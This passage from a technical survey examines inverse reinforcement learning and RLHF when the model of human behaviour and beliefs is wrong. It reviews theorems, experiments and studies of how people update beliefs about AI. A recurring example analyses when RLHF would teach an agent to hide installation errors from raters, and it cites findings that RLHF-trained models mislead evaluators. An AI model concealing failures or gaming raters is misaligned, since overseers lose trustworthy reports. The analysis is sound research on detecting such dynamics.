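The expectation on the right is the model's average error over the states the person visits, under their true rewards. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the log-probability of any action against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Each curve then has at most one peak, so once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further.

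With unlimited data, the learner chooses the θ̃ that minimises K(θ), the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction for θ. The model's log-probabilities curve downwards at a rate of at least c, so K curves upwards at least as fast, and K(θ*) exceeds K(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Since K(θ̃) cannot be negative, the squared error ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most 2K(θ*)/c. Hong and colleagues require the curvature condition for both the person and the model, but this proof uses it only for the model.

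Suppose the owner chooses between the hallway and the rug, with a true gap of 3, but picks at random 10% of the time. The learner does not account for the random choices and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.2. If it knows that the gap is between −5 and 5, c is about 0.0079. The model's error, measured as a divergence, is only 0.00046, so the theorem limits the error in the gap to 0.34. The learner infers a gap of 2.68, an error of 0.32. The theorem limits the squared error, so halving the 0.34 limit would require a quarter of the divergence.

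The guarantee weakens quickly if large gaps are possible. If the gap could be anywhere between −100 and 100, c would fall below one ten-billionth, because the model's predictions hardly change once a choice is nearly certain. The bound would then no longer limit the error. Large errors do occur in that range, since the same random choices make the learner estimate a true gap of 100 as less than 15, as shown earlier.

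Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, a person at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid goes up if a reward θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, because going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Frequent upward moves therefore don't show whether θ is low or high, and a slight error in the learner's model could lead it to favour the wrong one.

### False beliefs about how actions work

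Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to people who, like the walkers who overlooked the notches, misunderstand what their actions do. Let Δ_P be the largest difference, summed over the possible next states, between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes they believe in. Corollary 4 states that

$$\mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]\le\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

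where |𝒜| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar result covers people who discount the future more heavily than the learner assumes.

The divergence thus grows at most in proportion to the error in the beliefs, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, roughly the values in Hong and colleagues' experiments, it is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs would then allow a divergence of 750, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The experiments are better evidence than this formula that moderate errors in the beliefs do moderate harm.

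The simplest experiments used three 8 × 4 grids with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when stopping early would have been safer. Others were short-sighted and stopped too soon. The learner assumed neither bias and inferred which of 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 the goal had. In all three grids, its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

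Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much their thrusters would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly. Small differences in behaviour again led to small errors in the inferred position.

To test this with human data, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the pilot was near-optimal at first, and the researchers gradually blended in more of the human policy. The inferred position improved as the model became more like the human policy.

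This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The models all lay on a direct path from the optimal pilot to the human one, whereas a researcher improving a model might fix one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen, with an example of a model that predicted behaviour better but led to worse inferences. Every experiment also involved inferring just one number, which leaves little room for the ambiguity that causes difficulty in larger problems.

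### Which errors a human model can tolerate

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford approach the question from the other side. They start with the rewards that would be good enough and work out which errors in the human model are compatible with them. In Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human model is a function that turns rewards into a policy. Let f be the learner's model and g the person's real way of behaving. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if

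1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are close enough, so that a learner using f infers acceptable rewards from a person who follows g;
2. the learner would also infer acceptable rewards if f were right;
3. g never produces a policy that is impossible under f;
4. f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate consider two meanings of "close enough". Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

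They prove that if f meets the second condition, it tolerates exactly those people who act as f predicts for some other, close-enough rewards. This makes it possible to work out what each standard model tolerates:

| The learner assumes the person is | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
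| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The optimality model tolerates no error in its account of how people behave if the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. It predicts the same behaviour for all such rewards, so anyone who acts as it predicts for one of them is acting exactly as it predicts for their true reward. The model can't meet the stricter requirement that the inferred reward rank all policies as the person would, even when it predicts behaviour correctly, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the person would rank the other policies.

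Errors do less harm under the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose the cup's owner takes the hallway 50% of the time, the rug 40% and the charger 10%, but the model with β = 0.2 predicts 58%, 32% and 10% from the owner's true rewards. The learner infers that the hallway is worth 1.1 more than the rug and 8 more than the charger, when the true differences are 3 and 9. It still correctly chooses the hallway. But if the robot ends up at the charger on 20% of its attempts to take the hallway, and the charger is worth 0, then attempting the hallway is truly worth 7.2 and the rug 6. The inferred values are 6.4 and 6.9, so the robot would choose the rug.

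False beliefs can easily cause errors beyond even this tolerance. An owner who usually thinks the hallway is blocked takes the rug most often, so their most common action is not their best one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for the kind of case that Skalse and Abate's condition allows. It assumes that a single reward function, slightly different from the true one, explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The assumption covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or a learner with the wrong β, which only rescales the rewards. It fits poorly when the demonstrator has a false belief about their surroundings,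 as with the walker who overlooked the notches, because rewards that explain the walker's route in one grid may not explain it in another.

### Slightly wrong discount rates and beliefs about the world

In the table, the learner is assumed to know the person's discount rate and how the person thinks their actions work. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models can't guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about either. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that being nearly right about both doesn't guarantee nearly correct rewards either, although they had at first expected it would.

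Measuring the error in an inferred reward function requires a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the list greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while replacing very small rewards with their negatives barely changes the list but reverses the ranking. A STARC distance instead removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking, rescales what is left to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. For the owner who chose 50%, 40% and 10%, the STARC distance between the inferred and true values of the three routes is about 0.1.

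A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead a learner to infer rewards that reverse a person's preference. Suppose a person who discounts with γ = 0.9 can go from A to C directly or through B, and the direct route is worth 1 more to them. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 could infer a reward of 181 for the step from A to B, −200 for the step from B to C and 0 for the direct route, because 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1. At the person's own discount rate, these rewards make the detour better, because 181 − 0.9 × 200 = +1. If the two discount rates were closer together, larger rewards would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 shows that for any error in the discount rate, in any environment where actions make a difference, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

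**Beliefs about the world.** Theorem 5 gives the same result for any error in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a floor that may be slippery. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the opposite rewards on the left. If they believe the floor is slippery, they step right because they expect an average reward of 1. A learner that assumes they know the floor is dry infers that they like moving right, but they would be better off moving left on a dry floor, where every step goes straight.

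A third result is that even a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can make a learner infer the opposite of their real preference. With β = 0.2, a person who values the hallway 0.01 more than the rug chooses the hallway 50.05% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.95% of the time. Such an error usually matters little when the person is nearly indifferent. However, Skalse and Abate prove that ruling out very small rewards doesn't prevent these errors, because large rewards can nearly cancel out, as 181 and −200 did, and leave the person almost indifferent.

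### Why the theorems do not conflict

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate when it calls reward inference highly brittle, but only half of Hong and colleagues' results support that. Their encouraging theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's discouraging ones because the theorems apply to different problems.

The most important difference is which rewards the learner considers possible. In the discount example, adding 0.91x to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtracting x from the second leaves every prediction of the learner's model unchanged, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction, c is zero, and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate build their counterexamples about discounting and transitions from such changes. Hong and colleagues exclude these changes by assuming that only one set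 of rewards fits best, which Skalse and Abate object is rarely true in practice. Lang and colleagues' bound for wrong belief matrices also avoids the problem by assuming that there is no ambiguity.

They also measure success differently. If the true gap between two actions is 0.1 and the learner infers −0.1, Hong and colleagues count a small error of 0.2, whereas the STARC distance is 1, the worst possible. Hong and colleagues measure errors in the parameters because in some environments even a slight error in the rewards can cause a large loss. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will act well on the rewards it infers.

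Hong and colleagues average over datasets from a person with one particular true reward function, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function. A single bizarre counterexample would break this guarantee. Skalse and Abate recognise this and describe a weaker version. If the true reward function very probably belongs to some smaller set, and the learner searches only that set, then a guarantee for the smaller set holds with the same high probability. For example, if only one step in the task has a non-zero reward, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal.

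A learner can therefore use knowledge about the rewards, such as that they are simple or mostly zero, to make up for some ignorance about the person, but only if that knowledge is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever remove all the errors from a human model, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Given their results, they recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get disastrous results without noticing.

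### How much harm the wrong bias does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations with known true rewards to measure how often reward inference goes wrong, which worst-case theorems don't show. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner, each by changing one part of the calculation an optimal planner uses. Some overestimated their control over random events, some were too optimistic about outcomes, some gave losses more weight than gains, and several were short-sighted in different ways.

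The planners acted in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner had 64 candidate reward functions and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from its human model or from a lack of evidence. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true rewards, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score 4.16.

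When the learner knew the planner's bias, how much it could infer about the reward depended on the bias, and all but one of the biases could let it infer more than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, planners that looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars in the same way whatever their reward function. The learner scored 1.383 on four possible reward functions (lower is better), barely better than the 1.386 it would get by ignoring the planners' behaviour. Planners that looked only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the learner scored 0.69.

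The learner did far worse when it instead assumed that every planner was Boltzmann-rational. The drop in performance was much larger than the differences between biases, and the learner could score worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, when a short-sighted planner heads for a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away, the learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

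The model didn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, a learner given the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when it used the wrong model of short-sightedness, treating a planner that looked a fixed number of steps ahead as one that discounted the future heavily, or the reverse.

Chan and colleagues simulated planners with one bias each and averaged the results over many environments and rewards. A roughly correct model can still fail in a particular case, as it did in the installation example when the learner overestimated the user's suspicion by more than 20%.

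## How people actually form beliefs about what an AI does

Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a learner that models people's beliefs could benefit from knowing, even roughly, which mistakes people make when they infer what an AI has done. People depart from exact Bayesian reasoning at every step, although some of their mistakes turn out to be harmless or even helpful to the learner.

### Checking an agent's work

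*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the installation example. Its 36 participants each received six short Python tasks involving a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

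Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Half of the programs that initially passed the checks were defective, so someone who knew the study design would have started by giving each of these programs a 50% chance of being defective. Participants did not know the design, but they saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, but their confidence hardly changed.

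In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but often by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

This causes difficulty for a learner that uses a belief matrix, because it needs a record of what the person observed. One person might approve code because they never tested a refund and saw only passing checks, while another might approve the same code because they tested a refund, saw the defect and misread it. A learner that has a record only of what was available on the screen would treat them alike.

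People's vigilance also changed from task to task. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But a fixed belief matrix could not represent a drop of any size, and a Bayesian would not usually regain much trust in an agent after a single success.

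Raters agree with each other much more when they can read the whole record of what an agent did. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI read every action and screenshot from agents operating a computer. Depending on the agent, pairs of students agreed in 89% to 99% of cases on whether it had completed its task. Two experts in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) agreed on 89% of 84 web-browsing episodes. Judging whether an agent kept to the rules is harder, and the human annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) struggled with it. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two raters can miss the same thing.

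A better agent's failures may be harder to spot. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compares 15 automated evaluators, and all of them accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 percentage points on average. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a related effect in human evaluators, who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% in question answering and 18.3% in programming. Those models are now old, but the result is what we would expect from the observation return, since training rewarded whatever looked right to the evaluator.

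### Inferring a goal from actions

The best support for the Bayesian picture comes from research on how people interpret each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer assumes that others plan sensibly towards their goals, and then works backwards from what they do:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

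This is inverse reinforcement learning with a person as the learner. The same researchers had tested the idea in two earlier papers. In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), the model fitted adults' predictions quantitatively and accounted, more loosely, for several inferences that infants make before they can speak. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) then compared several versions of the model with people's judgements in two experiments, which covered the goals people infer during an action and those they infer afterwards.

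Inverse planning suggests that a person's prior over policies might come from their beliefs about the agent's goals. Nobody can keep track of a probability for every possible policy, but a person can hold probabilities for a few goals, and each goal implies a policy if the agent plans sensibly. Suppose a user thinks the agent installing CUDA is probably trying to get the software working, but might be trying to look successful. Only the second goal gives the agent a reason to hide errors by discarding the messages. The user's prior odds that the agent will hide an error rather than stop would then depend largely on which goal they think it has.

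An agent might suppress error messages for a reason unrelated to its goal, for instance because it learned a command from other people's scripts that happens to suppress them. A user who thinks only in terms of goals would give that policy a prior probability close to zero, so a log with no error messages would not make them suspect it.

It is less clear how far people think about AI agents in this way. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), people were asked to infer an AI agent's goal, and a belief model that built in realistic human behaviour matched their answers better than one that assumed optimal behaviour. But some users do not seem to start from goals. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which people commonly expected an AI assistant to follow rigid rules, such as a decision tree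 or a database lookup. The users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) used trial and error to work out what an agent would do, and their ideas remained incomplete and tied to particular tasks. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole job.

### Underweighting the evidence and the prior

A person with a sensible prior can still combine it badly with the evidence. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the example of two urns, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the probability that the urn is the mostly red one at 70% or 80%, but it is 97%.

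The economist David Grether introduced a formula that describes such errors with two exponents. For two hypotheses A and B and some evidence S, a person's odds after seeing the evidence are

$$\frac{\hat P(A\mid S)}{\hat P(B\mid S)}=\left[\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}\right]^{c}\left[\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right]^{d}$$

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours A over B, and the second is the prior odds. Bayes' rule has c = d = 1. A person with c below 1 underweights the evidence, which psychologists often call conservatism, and a person with d below 1 underweights the prior, which is base-rate neglect. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) concludes from a large review of experiments that people generally make both errors.

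To measure c separately, Benjamin pooled experiments in which both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, so the prior odds were 1 and d had no effect. The average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. In Edwards's example, where the correct odds are about 30 to 1, an exponent of 0.38 gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78%, which is close to what people say. People do better with a single piece of evidence, for which c averaged 0.70.

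People respond mainly to proportions, which is why c falls as evidence accumulates. Kahneman and Tversky asked a similar question about two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in the first deck carried one mark, and two-thirds of the cards in the second carried another. When people saw samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, each with two-thirds favouring the first deck, their median probability for that deck was 68%, 70% and 70%. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. A rater who treats an agent's record this way would learn little more from sixty episodes than from six.

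Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that if people underweight their current belief at every update, their beliefs come to reflect mostly the latest evidence. With a weight of d = 0.6 on the current belief, for example, a piece of evidence keeps 60% of its weight after one further update and 36% after two. This would fit the coding participants' short-lived vigilance after a visible failure, though nobody has tested whether it is the cause.

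Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) estimated both exponents for people taking advice from an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, they showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then said which answer was more likely, and participants could revise their estimates. The best-fitting exponents were 0.51 for the AI's advice and 0.78 for the participant's earlier belief.

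### What these errors do to the installation example

The following calculation applies Grether's formula to Lang and colleagues' installation example and is not from any of these papers. The two hypotheses are that the agent installed CUDA with errors hidden and that it stopped after the driver. Their prior odds are k, as before, and the likelihood ratio of a silent log is f, the probability that an installation fails. The user's odds after a silent log are therefore

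$$f^{\,c}\,k^{\,d}$$

With r = 1, these odds must exceed 5 for RLHF to stop rewarding hidden errors.

| How the user updates | Odds after a silent log if k = 12 and half of installations fail | k needed if half fail | k needed if a tenth fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes (c = 1, d = 1) | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| Base-rate neglect only (c = 1, d = 0.6, an illustrative value) | 2.2 | 46 | 680 |
| Kovach and colleagues' exponents (c = 0.51, d = 0.78) | 4.9 | 12.4 | 35 |

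Suppose a user thinks the agent is twelve times as likely to hide errors as to stop. If the user applied Bayes' rule exactly, they would deter hiding. With d = 0.6, their odds of hiding versus stopping after a silent log are only 2.2, so the agent learns to hide errors.

The third row is less bad because the two errors have opposite effects on the user's suspicion. A silent log is evidence that the agent stopped, so a user who underweights it stays more suspicious than they should be. If only a tenth of installations fail, the silent log is stronger evidence of stopping, and underweighting it matters more. In that case, a user with both biases needs less prior suspicion than an exact Bayesian to deter hiding.

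People's departures from Bayes' rule also affect a learner that models the user's beliefs but assumes they follow the rule. With the background knowledge it had in the earlier calculation, this learner hides errors if it overstates the user's suspicion by more than 20%. For k = 12, f = 1/2 and d = 0.6, it assumes a suspicion of 0.86 when the user's is 0.69, an overstatement of 24%, so it hides errors. With Kovach and colleagues' exponents, it overstates suspicion by at most 4% for any k when half of installations fail, so it always installs openly. Assuming exact Bayesian updating would therefore be a harmless mistake in this case if people judged agents the way they judge faces.

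There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The exponents describe beliefs about strangers' ages, and two other models fitted Kovach and colleagues' data better than Grether's formula. Participants who were nearly sure that someone was under 21 overreacted when the AI disagreed, raising their probability that the person was 21 or older from 2.5% to 32% on average. Bayes' rule would have raised it only to about 7% if the AI's advice were independent of what they had seen in the photograph. Participants who had put the probability at between 40% and 50% underreacted, moving by only 8 points when Bayes' rule would have moved them by about 24. No pair of exponents can reproduce this pattern, because in Grether's formula the revision shrinks to nothing as the prior approaches certainty.

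### Beliefs about how reliable an AI is

Some studies measure what people expect of an AI before they see it work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). Before each task, participants said how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right, and what they would think after one right answer or one wrong one.

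The hypothetical questions show how firmly someone holds a belief. If a person starts at 60% and says they would move to 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one, they are giving their prior the same weight as nine earlier answers. The researchers could then calculate how far each person should move after every real answer. On average, people moved about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried their opinion from one task to the next, even though the tasks had little in common. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher.

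The average was misleading. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported beliefs had not moved at all. The rest had moved, on average, 95% as much as Bayesian updating would require. A learner that modelled everyone as updating half as much as a Bayesian would therefore get the average right but most individual answers wrong. The 95% figure probably overstates how much people update, because it excludes every case in which they did not react. However, an unchanged report does not prove an unchanged belief, since people may not bother to move a slider by two points.

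People also use an AI's performance on one kind of question to predict its performance on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a language model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. These judgements were consistent enough to predict, but they were not always correct. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. This may be partly because people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. A rater who has watched an agent write excellent code may therefore be too ready to believe that it also reported its errors.

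The wording of an answer can also change people's beliefs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) finds that a language model's own confidence was generally a better guide to whether its answers were right than people's confidence in those answers. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. An agent's report on its own work is part of what a rater observes, so a more confident report could raise the rater's opinion of the work even if the work is no better.

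When people cannot judge an AI's work themselves, they rely on other signs that it is correct. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought it looked legitimate, and shipped it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Trusting agreement is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but similar training could lead both to make the same one.

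### Missing priors and disagreeing raters

A prior over policies includes more than a belief about reliability. Two users can agree that an agent completes 70% of its tasks, while one expects it to admit its failures and the other expects it to hide them. In the installation example, only the belief about what the agent does when it fails affects k. None of the experiments described here measured, before people saw an agent's work, how likely they thought it was to hide a failure, so there is no measured value of k for the calculation above.

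Any such value would also vary from person to person. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' initial estimates of the assistant's accuracy were 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. About one in twelve of Kovach and colleagues' participants never changed an answer in response to the AI.

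These differences matter because developers usually pool their raters' answers. Suppose some raters never suspect a hidden failure and the rest are certain of one whenever the log is silent. With r = 1 and β = 0.2, a trusting rater prefers a silent log to an open failure 73% of the time, because they think the agent sensibly stopped. A suspicious rater prefers the open failure only 55% of the time, because they think it is only slightly better than a hidden one. The pooled answers favour the silent log once more than 18% of raters are trusting, so the agent would learn to hide its errors even if four in five raters were certain it was hiding them.

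## Learning or relaxing the belief model

Raters differ in what they suspect, so a learner might try to infer each person's beliefs from the same answers it uses to infer their values. The installation example shows why this is hard. A user who values a silent log at −1 could have a suspicion of 1/3 and a penalty of 6 for a hidden failure, or a suspicion of 1/2 and a penalty of 4. As in the earlier calculation, the agent should install openly in the first case and hide errors in the second. The learner could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more answers about the same log.

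### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's beliefs, biases and choice rule. As noted earlier, any reward function can explain any policy with the right planner. Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation, but here the simplest explanations include three absurd ones:

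- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

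Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Running the planner on the rewards gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of that description and a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. We can also take a sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

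They also give an example in which the two explanations differ in what the person believes. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her rewards in the second case are the negative of those in the first.

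Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as possible, assuming a programming language in which the extra operations are short. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. They reason that it would have to specify many details about human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

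People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine make such judgments too.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that the impossibility result depends on leaving the choice rule open. If the learner fixes that rule, each combination of values and beliefs predicts specific behaviour, so the data can rule some combinations out. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several may remain, as happens with the silent log, where the choice rule is fixed but the suspicion and the penalty can still trade off against each other.

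### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

The learner can separate the user's beliefs from their values if it observes them in a situation where their values are already known. Suppose a hidden failure is known to have a value of −6 to the user when they install one particular program. If they value a silent log at −1, their suspicion must be 1/3. The learner can then use that suspicion to interpret their answers about other programs, where the penalty is unknown.

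It matters whether the learner carries over the policy prior or the suspicion derived from it. As shown earlier, the same prior can give a suspicion of 1/3 for a program that fails half the time and 1/11 for one that fails 10% of the time. If the learner reused the 1/3 for the more reliable program, it would infer a penalty of 1.6 instead of the true 6, and would hide errors. It would infer the correct penalty if it reused the prior.

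Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this strategy for beliefs about what one's own actions do. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here T̃ is the person's belief about where each action leads, and V is the value they expect from the next state onwards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes T̃ is correct and solves for the rewards R. Reddy and colleagues first solve for T̃ in tasks where they know R, then use it to infer R in new tasks.

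Observing a person on one known task is not enough to identify their believed dynamics, T̃. If they always head for the same target, the learner can explain anything they do by supposing they think every action leads straight there. Using several targets rules out this explanation, because the same T̃ has to explain movement towards all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in a 7 × 7 grid who had mixed up the four direction buttons. The method recovered the mix-up more accurately as the number of known tasks grew, and did better when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to infer these people's rewards, but succeeded when it used the learned T̃. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together, without known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than inverse reinforcement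 learning with the learned T̃.

They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine known landing sites. The players flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then replaced each action with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

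This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the method found what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever a player believes. The study did not compare the assistance with simply slowing the game down. It also did not test whether the learned beliefs helped to infer what real people wanted.

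### Raters who misjudge a robot

Gong and Zhang address a case closer to RLHF, in which people rate a robot but are wrong about what it can do. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. A learner that assumes the owner knows will wrongly infer that the owner dislikes a sensible route.

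In their model, the rater works out what they would expect a good robot to do, given their own values and their beliefs about its abilities. The rating depends on how well the robot's actions match that expectation:

$$\text{rating}=\text{maximum}\times\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here π̃ is the policy the rater expects. If π̃ gave the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the rating would be 60% of the maximum. The learner adjusts its estimates of the rater's values and beliefs together until the predicted ratings match the real ones. It doesn't need any tasks with known goals, but it relies on the assumed formula and on prior probabilities for the rater's values and beliefs.

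In a simulation, raters thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. A method that did not assume the raters understood the robot inferred rewards with an error of 12.2. When the same method did assume this, the error was 26.7 and the inferred rewards moved towards the opposite of the true ones. An existing method for learning rewards and beliefs together, which Gong and Zhang adapted to ratings, had an error of 16.4.

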